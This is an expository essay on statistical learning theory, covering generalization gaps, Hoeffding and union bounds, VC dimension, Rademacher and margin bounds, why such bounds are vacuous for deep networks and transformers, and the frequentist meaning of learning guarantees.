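# Statistical learning theory as a foundation for machine learning, and the dispute over its relevance to deep learning

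## Risk, training error and the gap between them

Statistical learning theory is the mathematics of prediction rules fitted to data. Its central question is why a rule that fits past cases should work on new ones. The standard answer is a guarantee that, given enough data and some limit on the rules to choose from, the error on new cases will very probably stay close to the error on the old ones. Textbooks present the theory as the foundation of machine learning, but researchers dispute whether it applies to deep neural networks, the kind of rule behind most current AI. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, introduces the theory's best-known measures and then calls them "powerless (as straightforwardly applied)" to explain why deep networks predict well.

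### Samples, predictors and losses

Suppose a program has to sort small photographs into ten kinds, such as aeroplanes, cats and ships. CIFAR-10, a standard research collection, supplies 50,000 photographs for training, each labelled with its kind. Learning theorists treat every pair of photograph and label as a draw from a *distribution*, a fixed assignment of probabilities to all possible pairs. Nobody knows this distribution, and the only information about it comes from the sample of labelled photographs. Theorists usually assume that the sample is *i.i.d.* (independent and identically distributed), which means that every pair comes from the same distribution and no draw influences another.

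That is a strong assumption, and it is more believable in some cases than in others. von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, accept it for handwritten digits collected from many writers but reject it for drug discovery, where chemists choose which compounds to test. Sometimes the population itself is unclear. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, give the example of trying to take a random sample of spoken English sentences. The theory assumes little else. The distribution can have any shape, and the labels can be partly random, for example because people make mistakes when labelling photographs or because a blurred picture could be either a cat or a dog.

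A *predictor* is a function f that takes a photograph and returns one of the ten labels. A *loss* puts a number on each mistake. Here it is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The *risk* R(f) is the average loss over the whole distribution, which in this example is simply the probability that f mislabels a fresh photograph. The *training error* R_S(f) is the average loss on the sample S that f was fitted to. The *generalization gap* is the difference between them, R(f) − R_S(f), and so

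R(f) = R_S(f) + gap.

Hardt and Recht call this identity a tautology, which it is, but it divides the work usefully. A computer can measure the training error and push it down. The gap is invisible from the sample alone, and that is where theory has to come in. (Usage in the literature is loose: some writers say "generalization error" for the gap and others for the risk.)

A small gap between risk and training error does not by itself make a predictor good. If cats are one of ten equally common kinds of photograph, a predictor that always answers "cat" is wrong on nine tenths of both the training photographs and new ones, so it is useless even though its gap is about zero.

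A learning method can return only certain predictors, which make up its *hypothesis class*. The most direct way to choose one is *empirical risk minimization*, which means picking the predictor in the class with the lowest training error and hoping that its risk is also low.

### A predictor fixed in advance

The hope is well founded in one case, that of a predictor which somebody fixed before seeing the sample. Perhaps an engineer wrote it by hand, or trained it last year on other photographs. On each fresh photograph such a predictor is right or wrong like the toss of a biased coin, and its error on n photographs is an average of n independent tosses. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits how far an average of this kind can stray from its expected value. For losses between 0 and 1,

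P( |R_S(f) − R(f)| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²),

where ε is the margin of error and P is the probability over the draw of the sample.

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for ε gives the margin at 95 per cent confidence, ε = √(ln 40 / 2n). For n = 10,000, this is √(3.69 / 20,000), or about 0.0136. If a fixed predictor mislabels 12 per cent of 10,000 fresh photographs, the interval for its risk is therefore roughly 10.6 to 13.4 per cent. An interval calculated this way misses the true risk for at most one sample in twenty. If the only concern is that the risk is higher than measured, the leading factor of 2 can be dropped from the inequality, which reduces the margin from 1.4 to 1.2 percentage points.

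The margin shrinks only with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many photographs. Dive into Deep Learning calculates that a margin of one point requires about 15,000 examples under the one-sided version of the inequality (the two-sided version requires about 18,400). The familiar bell-curve approximation gives 10,000, the size of many standard test sets.

The formula assumes nothing about the predictor except that it was fixed beforehand. The same 1.4 points apply to a one-line rule and to a network with a billion parameters, so practitioners can check either on a test set, which is data kept out of training.

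The bound is tighter when the predictor makes no mistakes. Hardt and Recht show that if the risk is above ε, the chance of getting n fresh cases right in a row is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is no more than exp(−εn). So if a fixed predictor gets all 10,000 fresh photographs right, its risk is below 0.03 per cent, at the same 95 per cent confidence.

### A predictor that has seen the answers

A different kind of predictor stores all 50,000 training photographs with their labels. Given a photograph, it returns the stored label if it has one and otherwise picks one of the ten labels at random. Its training error is zero, but almost no new photograph is an exact copy of a stored one, so it is wrong on about nine in ten new photographs. Applying the last paragraph's argument to its 50,000 correct training answers would lead to the false conclusion that its risk is below 0.006 per cent, when the true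 risk is about 90 per cent. Dive into Deep Learning uses a similar memorizing scheme to make the point that zero training error does not by itself show that a predictor will do well on new data.

Hoeffding's inequality still holds for the table. If the finished table is tested on a second sample, its error there will be close to 90 per cent, as the inequality implies. The inequality does not apply to the training sample because the table was built from that sample, so the two are not independent. The table's losses on its training photographs are zero by construction, rather than random like coin tosses, so they give no information about the risk. Misleading samples are extremely rare for any particular table, but the recipe takes whatever sample is drawn and builds a table for which that sample is misleading.

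A rule that memorizes its training data can still predict well. If the table instead answers an unknown photograph with the label of the most similar stored one, it becomes the nearest-neighbour rule, and its training error is still zero. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf calculate the risk of this rule in a simple case with two labels, where the same label is correct everywhere but a tenth of all labels, stored and new, are flipped at random. The rule errs when exactly one of the two labels involved, the stored one or the new one, is flipped, which happens with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18 per cent. The best possible rule has a risk of 10 per cent, and guessing has a risk of 50 per cent. The nearest-neighbour rule predicts far better than the original table, but this difference doesn't appear in the training error, which is zero for both.

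Ordinary fitting has a milder form of the same problem. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, compares it to choosing an archer for a competition after seeing each candidate take one shot. If a poor archer hits the bull's-eye once in a hundred shots, a single poor archer will seldom fool the selectors. But if 500 poor archers try out, the chance that at least one hits is above 99 per cent, and the selectors may well choose that one. The archers are the predictors in the hypothesis class, and their trial shots are the predictors' results on the training data. Inviting more archers makes it more likely that a good one is present, but also that a lucky poor one is chosen. Seldin adds that the effect doesn't depend only on the number of candidates, because similar predictors tend to be lucky together.

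The modern treatment of this problem starts with the Soviet mathematicians Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971). Their paper, *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, begins from Bernoulli's theorem, which states that the frequency of an event in independent trials approaches its probability as the number of trials grows. If the event is "f mislabels the photograph", its frequency in the sample is the training error of f and its probability is the risk. To choose among predictors using one sample, we need the frequencies to approach the probabilities for a whole class of events together, and this convergence can fail even in very simple examples. Vapnik and Chervonenkis had a draft of their results in 1966, announced them in 1968 and published the proofs in 1971. The proofs give conditions under which convergence holds for the whole class, and these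 conditions became the basis of the classical guarantees.

Valiant (1984) came to the subject separately, from computer science. *A Theory of the Learnable* defines learning as acquiring a program by any means other than explicit programming. It calls a class of programs learnable if, for any h and any distribution of cases, some algorithm finds, with probability at least 1 − 1/h, a program that is wrong on at most a fraction 1/h of cases. The new element was a limit on the algorithm's running time, which may grow only polynomially (like a fixed power, not exponentially) with h and the size of the problem.

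Valiant also uses an example to explain when a lookup table would be good enough. An urn holds a huge number of marbles of S types. If someone draws 2h(S + ln h) marbles, then with probability at least 1 − 1/h, the types missing from the sample together make up less than 1/h of the urn. For ten types and h = 100, that means about 2,900 draws, whatever the proportions of the types. If all the marbles are different, a small sample provides almost no information about the rest. Photographs are like marbles that are all different, so a method that learns from them has to rely on some similarity between cases that are not identical.

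### Where the risk comes from

The gap compares one predictor's results on two sets of data. It is also possible to ask why a predictor's risk is as high as it is, and here four things contribute. Let R* be the lowest risk that any function could have, h* the best predictor in the hypothesis class, f̂ the one with the lowest training error, and f̃ the one that the computer actually returns, which may differ from f̂ because the search for the minimum stopped early. Then

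R(f̃) = R* + [R(h*) − R*] + [R(f̂) − R(h*)] + [R(f̃) − R(f̂)].

R* is the *best achievable error*. It is above zero whenever the photograph leaves the label uncertain, and no amount of data or computing will reduce it. The first bracket is the *approximation error*, which is above zero when the class contains no ideal predictor. For example, rules that only add up weighted pixel values may be unable to separate cats from dogs, whatever the weights. The second bracket is the *estimation error*, which arises because a finite sample can make the wrong member of the class look best. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, added the third, the *optimization error*, to account for an incomplete search.

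A larger class usually lowers the approximation error and raises the estimation error, while more data lowers the estimation error. A rough search adds optimization error but saves time. Bottou and Bousquet show that when computing time is the limiting resource, a rough search that gets through more examples can give a lower total error. The optimization error can be negative, because f̂ has the lowest training error but not necessarily the lowest risk.

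Learning theory has traditionally had, in von Luxburg and Schölkopf's words, "a strong focus on the estimation error". The link to the gap becomes visible when one splits that error again:

R(f̂) − R(h*) = [R(f̂) − R_S(f̂)] + [R_S(f̂) − R_S(h*)] + [R_S(h*) − R(h*)].

The middle bracket is never positive, because f̂ has the lowest training error in the class. The last bracket concerns h*, which depends on the distribution and the class but not on the sample, so Hoeffding's inequality applies. With 50,000 photographs, this bracket is within about 0.6 percentage points of zero at 95 per cent confidence. The remaining bracket is the gap of the fitted predictor, which the inequality does not cover. Most of the classical theory tries to bound this gap. Even a tight bound does not show whether the class contains a good predictor.

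### Deep networks and gradient descent

A deep network is a predictor made of layers. In the photograph example, the input is a list of numbers giving the brightness of each pixel in each colour. Each layer multiplies the list it receives by a table of weights, adds a second set of numbers, and passes every result through a simple fixed function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The output becomes the next layer's input. The last layer produces ten scores, and the network predicts the label with the highest score. The weights and added numbers in all the layers are the *parameters*. Their values determine the predictor, so the network's hypothesis class is the set of all functions it can compute as the parameters vary.

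Training searches for parameter values with a low training error. The number of mistakes is a poor guide for this search because, as lecture notes on the blog Windows on Theory point out, accuracy is not differentiable, so it gives no slope to follow. Practitioners therefore minimize a smooth substitute, such as a penalty that grows as the score of the correct label falls. *Gradient descent* computes how this substitute loss, averaged over all the training examples, would change with a slight change in each parameter, then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. *Stochastic* gradient descent does the same with one randomly chosen example at a time, or in practice a small batch. Each step is less precise but takes far less computation, and training consists of a great many steps.

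This search is not guaranteed to succeed. Finding the lowest training error is computationally intractable in the worst case even for two-layer networks, as Hardt and Recht note, but in practice it is often easy. They report results on CIFAR-10 for a common design called Inception, with 1,649,402 parameters, or about 33 for each training photograph. After training, the network correctly labelled all 50,000 training photographs and about 89 per cent of the test photographs. Without the two usual precautions against fitting the sample too closely (training on randomly cropped copies of the photographs, and a penalty on large parameters), it still labelled nearly 86 per cent of the test photographs correctly. The lookup table also labels every training photograph correctly, but it is right on only 10 per cent of the test photographs.

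## Guarantees that hold for a whole class of predictors

Hoeffding's inequality applies to a predictor fixed in advance, but training produces a predictor that depends on the sample. The classical solution is to bound the gap between training error and expected error simultaneously for all the predictors that training could return, so that the bound holds for whichever one it does return.

### Finitely many predictors

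Let F be a hypothesis class with a finite number |F| of predictors, fixed before anyone draws the sample. For each f in F taken alone, the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality gives

P( R(f) − R_S(f) ≥ ε ) ≤ exp(−2nε²).

The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. Probability theorists call this the *union bound*. Here it gives

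P( some f in F has R(f) − R_S(f) ≥ ε ) ≤ |F| exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε produces the finite-class bound. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, every f in F satisfies

R(f) − R_S(f) ≤ √( (ln|F| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

Because the guarantee holds for all the predictors at once, it holds for the one that training returns, regardless of the training method. Hardt and Recht point out that the same form, the square root of the ratio of complexity to n, recurs in the theory with different measures of complexity. Here the complexity is the logarithm of the number of predictors in the class.

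The bound grows slowly with the size of the class because it depends on the logarithm of the number of predictors. With 50,000 photographs and 95 per cent confidence, it is 0.55 percentage points for a single predictor, 1.0 for a thousand and 1.3 for a million. Similarly, Seldin's selectors need to allow for only a little more luck when they have a thousand times as many archers to choose from. The bound overstates the effect of luck, because the union bound adds up the predictors' chances of a misleadingly good score as if no two could have one on the same sample.

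### Why the lowest training error is a reasonable choice

A class has the *uniform convergence* property if, for every margin ε and every δ, some sample size is large enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the training error of every predictor in the class is within ε of its risk. "Uniform" means that the same sample size works for all predictors in the class and all distributions. The two-sided form of the argument above shows that every finite class has this property.

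Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, use it to justify empirical risk minimization in one line. Suppose every training error is within ε/2 of the corresponding risk. As before, let f̂ be the predictor with the lowest training error and h* the one with the lowest risk in the class. Then

R(f̂) ≤ R_S(f̂) + ε/2 ≤ R_S(h*) + ε/2 ≤ R(h*) + ε.

The outer two steps use uniform convergence, and the middle step uses the fact that no predictor has a lower training error than f̂. The estimation error is therefore at most ε. For a finite class, 2 ln(2|F|/δ)/ε² examples are enough. With a thousand predictors, for example, about 53,000 photographs are enough to bring the chosen predictor within two percentage points of the best, with 95 per cent confidence.

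### Counting labellings instead of predictors

Most classes of interest are infinite because their parameters can be any real numbers, so ln|F| is infinite too. On a finite sample, however, most of these predictors give exactly the same answers as others in the class. For example, suppose each rule labels points on a line "yes" to the left of some threshold and "no" to the right. There are infinitely many thresholds, but they produce only 101 different patterns of labels on 100 distinct points.

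Vapnik and Chervonenkis built their theory on this observation, for predictors with two possible labels. A class *shatters* a set of points if, for every way of labeling those points, some predictor in the class produces that labeling. The *VC dimension* of the class is the size of the largest set it shatters, or infinite if it shatters sets of every size. Proving that the VC dimension is d requires finding just one set of d points that the class shatters and showing that it shatters no set of d + 1 points.

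*Intervals on a line.* Each predictor outputs 1 inside some interval and 0 outside it. Intervals can shatter two points, since an interval can cover both, either one or neither. With three points, no interval can contain the outer two and leave out the middle one, so the VC dimension is 2.

A half-plane predictor outputs 1 on one side of a straight line and 0 on the other. Half-planes can produce all eight labellings of three points that form a triangle, but never all sixteen labellings of four points. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, no line can separate it from them. If the four points form a convex quadrilateral, no line can separate one pair of opposite corners from the other pair. If three of the points lie on a line, no half-plane can contain the outer two without the middle one, just as no interval can. The VC dimension is therefore 3, which is also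 the number of parameters needed to describe a half-plane.

For sine waves, the VC dimension no longer matches the number of parameters. Each predictor has a single parameter θ and answers 1 where sin(θx) is positive and 0 elsewhere. Setting θ to 2π, 4π, 8π and 16π gives the points 7/32 and 11/32 the labels 11, 10, 01 and 00, so the family shatters the pair. This works because of the points' binary expansions, 0.00111 and 0.01011. At θ = 2π, a point is labelled 1 if its first fractional digit is 0, and 0 if that digit is 1. Each doubling of θ moves to the next digit. For any k, the family also shatters k numbers whose first 2ᵏ fractional digits, read position by position across the numbers, run through all the patterns, with a final 1 at the end of each number. The class therefore has infinite VC dimension with only one parameter.

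On a real computer, the sine family has a finite VC dimension because θ can take only finitely many values. Shattering k points takes at least 2ᵏ different predictors, so a finite class F has VC dimension at most log₂|F|, and the sine family with a 32-bit θ cannot shatter more than 32 points. The dimension can also be far below this limit. For example, a computer can store billions of different thresholds on a line, but their VC dimension is still 1.

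A finite VC dimension limits the number of labellings a class can produce on samples of any size. A lemma proved independently by Sauer, by Shelah and Perles, and by Vapnik and Chervonenkis shows that a class of VC dimension d produces at most (em/d)ᵈ labellings of m points when m > d + 1, where e ≈ 2.718. The count can double with each added point up to m = d, but beyond that it grows no faster than a fixed power of m. On 100 points, for example, intervals produce only 5,051 of the roughly 10³⁰ possible labellings.

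### The learnability theorem

A class is *learnable* in the sense of the theorem if some algorithm, given enough i.i.d. examples, has probability at least 1 − δ of returning a predictor whose risk is within ε of the lowest in the class. The number of examples may depend on ε and δ but not on the distribution. Theorists call this *PAC learning*, for "probably approximately correct". The definition here omits Valiant's limit on running time, so learnability depends only on whether the data are sufficient.

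The theorem states that a class of two-label predictors is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth established the link to Valiant's definition in 1989. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a recent text on deep learning theory, calls finite VC dimension "exactly the right distribution-free combinatorial condition". The theorem also gives the price. Up to constant factors, the necessary and sufficient number of examples is

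(d + ln(1/δ)) / ε².

If the class contains a perfect predictor, the number of examples required falls to between (d + ln(1/δ))/ε and (d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε. For a VC dimension d of 100 and a margin ε of one percentage point, ignoring constants, it falls from about a million to at most some tens of thousands.

The proof that a finite dimension is sufficient extends the argument for finite classes by replacing the unknown risk with the error on an imaginary second sample of n examples from the same distribution. If some predictor's training error is far from its risk, its errors on the two samples will usually be far apart, so it is enough to show that such a gap between samples is rare. The infinite class can label the 2n points in at most (2en/d)ᵈ ways. For intervals and two samples of 50,000, there are about five billion labellings. The examples from the two samples are then paired up,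 and a coin toss for each pair decides which example goes in which sample. This changes no probabilities, because the examples are i.i.d., and it turns the gap for any one labelling into an average of random signs, to which Hoeffding's inequality applies. The union bound over all the labellings finishes the proof, since a power of n multiplied by something exponentially small in n goes to zero.

Conversely, suppose that the VC dimension is infinite and a learning algorithm uses n examples. The class shatters some set of 2n points. Let the distribution be uniform on these points, and label each by a fair coin toss. The sample contains at most half of the points, and their labels give no information about the others, so the algorithm can do no better than guess there. On average, it mislabels at least a quarter of all the points, so its average error must be at least this high for some fixed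 labelling. Because the class shatters the set, it contains a predictor that gets every point right under that labelling. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David state the result as a risk of at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. The same argument, applied to the class of all functions, proves the no-free-lunch theorem: every learning algorithm fails on some distribution that another algorithm can learn.

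For two-label classification, the theorem also implies that no method can learn a class without uniform convergence. When uniform convergence holds, plain empirical risk minimization succeeds. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David warn that this equivalence between learnability and uniform convergence does not extend to all learning problems. In some, a class is learnable even though uniform convergence fails.

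The theorem also has a technical condition that its usual statements do not emphasize: the class must be regular enough for the probabilities in the proof to exist. *A Borel Concept Class of VC Dimension One* (2026) proves from the standard axioms of set theory that the guarantee can fail without this condition. Its counterexample is a class of VC dimension 1, together with a rule that always fits the training data perfectly. This cannot happen with predictors that a computer can store, because there are only countably many of them.

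A more practical weakness is the size of the constants. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David derive one explicit version, which bounds the gap by √(8d ln(en/d)/n) + √(2 ln(2/δ)/n). For half-planes and 50,000 examples, this bound is about 8 percentage points. Treating the same half-planes as a finite class, described by three 32-bit numbers, gives a bound of 2.6 points. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David recommend this "discretization trick" for rough estimates, with the caveat that the bound then depends on how the machine stores numbers.

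### Random signs, margins and norms

The VC dimension describes the worst arrangement of points and ignores the data at hand. *Rademacher complexity* uses the actual sample. Attach to each training example z_i a random sign σ_i, +1 or −1 with equal probability, and see how well the class can line up with the signs:

Rad_S(F) = average over the signs of max over f in F of (1/n) Σ σ_i f(z_i).

To bound the gap, theorists apply this to the losses of the predictors. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David explain the definition as a repeated experiment. The signs split the sample at random into two parts, and the maximum finds the predictor whose losses on the two parts differ most. If even that predictor shows little difference, training error is a good guide to risk. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor's gap is at most

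2 × (average of Rad_S over samples) + √(2 ln(2/δ)/n).

A class that can produce every pattern of right and wrong answers on the sample has a complexity of 1/2, so the bound exceeds 1 and is useless.

The advantage over counting shows in linear predictors. Such a predictor multiplies each of the input's coordinates by a weight and adds up the results, which mathematicians write as ⟨w, x⟩. Suppose that the weight vector w has length (*norm*) at most B and that every input has length at most D. For given signs, the best w points in the direction of the sum Σ σ_i x_i, and the maximum equals B/n times the length of that sum. The sum is a random walk of n steps, each no longer than D. Because the signs are independent, the cross terms cancel on average and the expected squared length is at most nD². The complexity is therefore at most

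BD / √n.

The result does not depend on the number of coordinates. A random walk of n steps ends about √n steps from its start, whether it takes place in three dimensions or three million.

This result concerns the number ⟨w, x⟩, while a classifier uses only its sign, and the sign can flip after a tiny change in w. The *margin* solves this problem. For a label y of +1 or −1, it is y⟨w, x⟩, which is positive when the answer is right and large when the input lies far on the correct side of the boundary. van Erven (2026), in *Machine Learning Theory 2026 Lecture 7*, presents the step as turning classification into regression, the prediction of a number. Replace the all-or-nothing loss by one that falls in a straight line from 1 at margin zero to 0 at margin γ. The new loss is never below the old one, and since its slope is only 1/γ, it raises the complexity by at most a factor of 1/γ. For weight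 vectors of length 1, this gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

risk ≤ (share of training examples with margin below γ) + 2D/(γ√n) + √(ln(4/δ)/2n).

For inputs of length at most 1, a margin of 0.1 and 50,000 examples, the last two terms add up to 0.096, whatever the number of coordinates. The VC bound given above, applied to linear classifiers with 10,000 coordinates, gives 2.1, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1.

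*Support vector machines*, among the most popular classifiers before deep learning, fit this analysis closely. The basic version chooses the boundary with the largest minimum margin among all those that separate the two kinds of training example. Practitioners often combine support vector machines with *kernels*, which in effect replace each input with a very long, sometimes infinite, list of features. A bound based on the number of parameters gives no useful guarantee with that many features, but the margin bound still applies. *Near-Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Support Vector Machines* (2020) sharpened the classical margin bounds and proved a nearly matching lower bound, which shows that there is little room for further improvement. *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces* (2025) closed the remaining gap between the upper and lower bounds, up to constant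 factors.

*Boosting* is the other success. It combines many weak predictors, often small decision trees, by a weighted vote. In the 1990s researchers noticed that its accuracy on test data often went on improving as they added trees, long after the combined predictor had become too complex for the standard bounds. Hardt and Recht present the explanation that theorists offered. If the weights are positive and add up to 1, the margin is the lead of the correct label in the vote, and the risk exceeds the share of training examples with a margin below θ by at most the order of

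√( (d ln n / θ² + ln(1/δ)) / n ),

where d is the VC dimension of the individual trees. The number of trees does not appear. Weighted averaging adds nothing to Rademacher complexity, because the best match to any pattern of signs is always one of the trees being averaged. Added trees can widen the margins at no cost in the bound. One may also pick θ after training, since the bound holds for all values of θ together.

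These margin bounds show the theory at its best, because they apply to methods that people used, depend on quantities that anyone can measure on the training sample, and explain how models with far more parameters than examples can predict well. But they need data with wide margins relative to the length of the inputs. The lecture notes *Crash course on learning theory, part 1* point out that this length can make the bounds depend on the number of coordinates again. If engineers scale each of d features separately to lie between −1 and 1, as they often do, an input can be as long as √d. When most features are zero, as with word counts in a short article, the length depends instead on the number of non-zero features.

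### A million parameters and 50,000 photographs

Now take a network with a million parameters, each stored in 32 bits, and train it on the 50,000 photographs of CIFAR-10. The parameters can take at most 2³²'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ combinations of values, so ln|F| is at most 32,000,000 × 0.693, or about 22.2 million. The finite-class bound is

√( 22,200,000 / 100,000 ) ≈ 15.

The term for 95 per cent confidence adds only 3 to the 22.2 million. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so this bound is vacuous. Even with one bit per parameter, the bound is 2.6, which is still above 1. With 32 bits per parameter, lowering the bound to 10 percentage points would require 1.1 billion photographs or a network with about 45 parameters.

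The VC dimension helps with thresholds, where a class of billions of predictors has a dimension of 1, but it does not help with networks. In *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) proved nearly matching upper and lower bounds for ReLU networks, the common design in which each unit replaces negative values with zero. With W parameters in L layers, the largest possible VC dimension lies between constant multiples of WL log(W/L) and WL log W. It is larger than the number of parameters by a factor that grows with depth.

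Their lower bound comes from an explicit construction that stores labels in the binary digits of the parameters, much like the sine example, and uses the later layers to read them out. In the simplest version, each stored number holds ten digits, and a network with 53 layers and a million parameters shatters nearly ten million points.

Recent papers extend this analysis to transformers, the networks behind current language models. Their distinctive part is *attention*, through which each position in a text draws on the others. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) analyses a simplified form, hard attention, in which each position uses only the positions with the highest score. The sample complexity then depends only logarithmically on the input length T. Real transformers use softmax attention, a weighted mixture of all positions, which is harder to analyse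 because it involves exponentials. *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers* (Dooley, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the VC dimension of a softmax transformer of fixed size grows no faster than the fourth power of the input length.

| Type of network | Largest VC dimension, up to constant factors | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Units that output only 0 or 1 | W log W | earlier results, summarized by Bartlett and colleagues |
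| ReLU | between WL log(W/L) and WL log W | Bartlett and colleagues |
| Transformer with hard attention | between WL log(TW/L) and WL log(TW) | Yang and colleagues |
| Transformer with softmax attention, fixed size | between T and T⁴ | Dooley and colleagues |

All these dimensions are finite, so by the theorem every one of the classes is learnable, but the theory requires many more examples than parameters. Practitioners train with many fewer examples than parameters, a mismatch van Erven calls "a first glimpse of a mystery". According to lecture slides from the University of Washington's *Generalization Theory for Deep Learning*, such bounds are "rarely non-trivial" with real values.

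### What follows from a bound of 15

A network with such a bound may still predict well. The bound is an upper limit, and a limit of 15 on an error rate allows every possible error rate. The Inception network, with its 1,649,402 parameters, has a finite-class bound of about 19, but its measured gap on CIFAR-10 was about 14 percentage points, even without the usual precautions against overfitting.

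The weaker conclusion that the network may fail on some distribution is correct for networks that shatter large sets, but it comes from the other half of the theory, the argument with coin-tossed labels. The 53-layer network, for example, shatters nearly ten million points. If each point has equal weight and a learning algorithm receives 50,000 examples, at least 99.5 per cent of the points remain unseen. Whatever the algorithm, there is some labelling that the network could reproduce perfectly but for which the algorithm's expected error is at least 49.7 per cent, hardly better than guessing.

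That distribution consists of millions of equally likely points whose labels are unrelated to one another. Photographs of cats and ships are not like that, and the bound gives no information for them. The VC dimension and the number of parameters depend only on the class, so they are the same whether the labels match the content of the pictures or are assigned by coin toss. The margin bounds show how much a fact about the data can lower the limit. For linear classifiers with 10,000 coordinates and 50,000 examples, it fell from 2.1 to under 0.1 once the inputs had length at most 1 and lay at least 0.1 from the boundary on the correct side.

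## In what sense the theory is a frequentist foundation

Every bound so far, vacuous or not, holds "with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample". Written out for a learning method A, which turns a sample S of n examples into a predictor A(S), the guarantee is that for every distribution D,

P( R(A(S)) ≤ R_S(A(S)) + ε ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where P is the probability over samples S drawn from D.

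The data distribution can be any distribution, but it is fixed before the sample is drawn, and only the sample is random. Suppose a thousand laboratories each collect 50,000 photographs from the same source, and each picks the predictor with the lowest training error from the same list of a thousand predictors. With δ = 0.05, the finite-class bound gives a margin of about one percentage point. On average, at least 950 laboratories end up with a predictor whose risk is at most one point above its training error. For the others, the risk may exceed the training error by much more, and the bound gives no way to tell which laboratories these are.

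The theory's guarantees are *frequentist*, which means they treat probability as the frequency of an outcome in repeated trials. Suppose a laboratory finds a training error of 12 per cent, and the theory gives a bound of 13 per cent on the predictor's risk, with 95 per cent confidence. The 95 per cent describes how reliable the method is across all the samples the laboratory might have drawn. It is not the probability that this predictor's risk is below 13 per cent, because that risk is a fixed number, perhaps 12.4 or 14.1 per cent, and is either below 13 per cent or not.

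### Confidence intervals and posteriors

A confidence interval is a guarantee of the same kind. For example, if a predictor mislabels 12 per cent of 10,000 fresh photographs, a confidence interval for its true error rate runs from 10.6 to 13.4 per cent. Uniform convergence gives such an interval for every predictor in a class, and on at least a fraction 1 − δ of samples, all the intervals contain the true error rates simultaneously.

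A Bayesian instead gives the unknown risk a probability distribution, called the *prior*, before looking at the data. Bayes's rule multiplies the prior by the probability of the observed data under each possible value of the risk, then rescales the result to give the *posterior*. If all risks between 0 and 1 were equally probable beforehand, the same 1,200 errors in 10,000 photographs give a posterior with 95 per cent of its weight within about 0.6 percentage points of 12 per cent. This range is narrower than Hoeffding's interval, but the frequentist bell-curve approximation also gives about 0.6, so the Bayesian method is not the reason. A Bayesian can correctly say that the risk probably lies in this range, but only if they started from that prior.

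| | What it assumes | What the 95 per cent refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence interval | i.i.d. data, and a predictor fixed without them | The share of samples whose interval contains the risk, for every distribution |
| Learning guarantee | i.i.d. data, and a hypothesis class fixed without them | The share of samples on which the bound holds for the predictor that training returns, for every distribution |
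| Bayesian posterior | A model of how the data arise, and a prior | The probability of a statement about the risk, given this one sample and the prior |

The value of a posterior depends on where the prior came from. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, distinguish two attitudes to the prior. For a subjective Bayesian, the prior records real beliefs, of the kind people reveal by betting, and the predictor that the posterior favours is the best choice given those beliefs. Most practitioners are more pragmatic. They trust the set of distributions that the prior covers, but choose the weights within it for convenience or to protect against the worst case. PAC-Bayes bounds also use a prior, but they are not Bayesian guarantees, because they hold for every data distribution.

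### A 75 per cent procedure that is certainly right

Berger and Wolpert's *The Likelihood Principle* (1988) uses a small example to show how far a procedure's success rate can be from what can be inferred from the data. Two independent measurements of an unknown number θ each equal θ + 1 or θ − 1, with equal probability. The procedure estimates θ by the average of the measurements if they differ, and by their common value minus 1 if they agree.

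Suppose θ is 10. The four equally likely pairs are (9, 11), (11, 9), (11, 11) and (9, 9). The procedure gives the correct answer, 10, for the first three pairs and 8 for the last. It is right 75 per cent of the time, whatever the value of θ. But somebody who has seen 9 and 11 knows for certain that θ is 10, because no other value could have produced both. Somebody who has seen 11 twice knows only that θ is 10 or 12, and without further information the two are equally likely. So 75 per cent is not a sensible figure to report once the data have been seen.

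Berger and Wolpert take such cases as a reason to base inference on the actual observations, preferably in a Bayesian way. A frequentist can reply that the figures of 100 and 50 per cent are also frequencies, obtained by averaging separately over the pairs that differ and the pairs that agree. Berger (2024) accepts this reply in *Learning Statistics From Counterexamples*. The example therefore does not refute frequentist statistics, but it does show that a success rate depends on which repetitions one averages over, and that averaging over all of them can leave out something already known from the data.

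The usual learning guarantees average over all possible samples. Margin bounds depend on the training sample, but their 95 per cent confidence level is still the frequency with which they hold over all samples that could have been drawn, including samples that look nothing like the observed one.

### What one sample supports

A person who trains a predictor usually has one sample and wants to know about the one predictor trained on it. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor: Regularization*, points out that drawing a conclusion about that predictor takes an extra step of reasoning, and describes two traditional ones. The statistician R. A. Fisher's step is that either the training error is close to the risk or something exceptional has happened, and it is reasonable to rule out the exceptional event. Jerzy Neyman's step concerns behaviour, in that someone who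 always acts as if the bound holds will, in the long run, be wrong in at most a fraction δ of cases.

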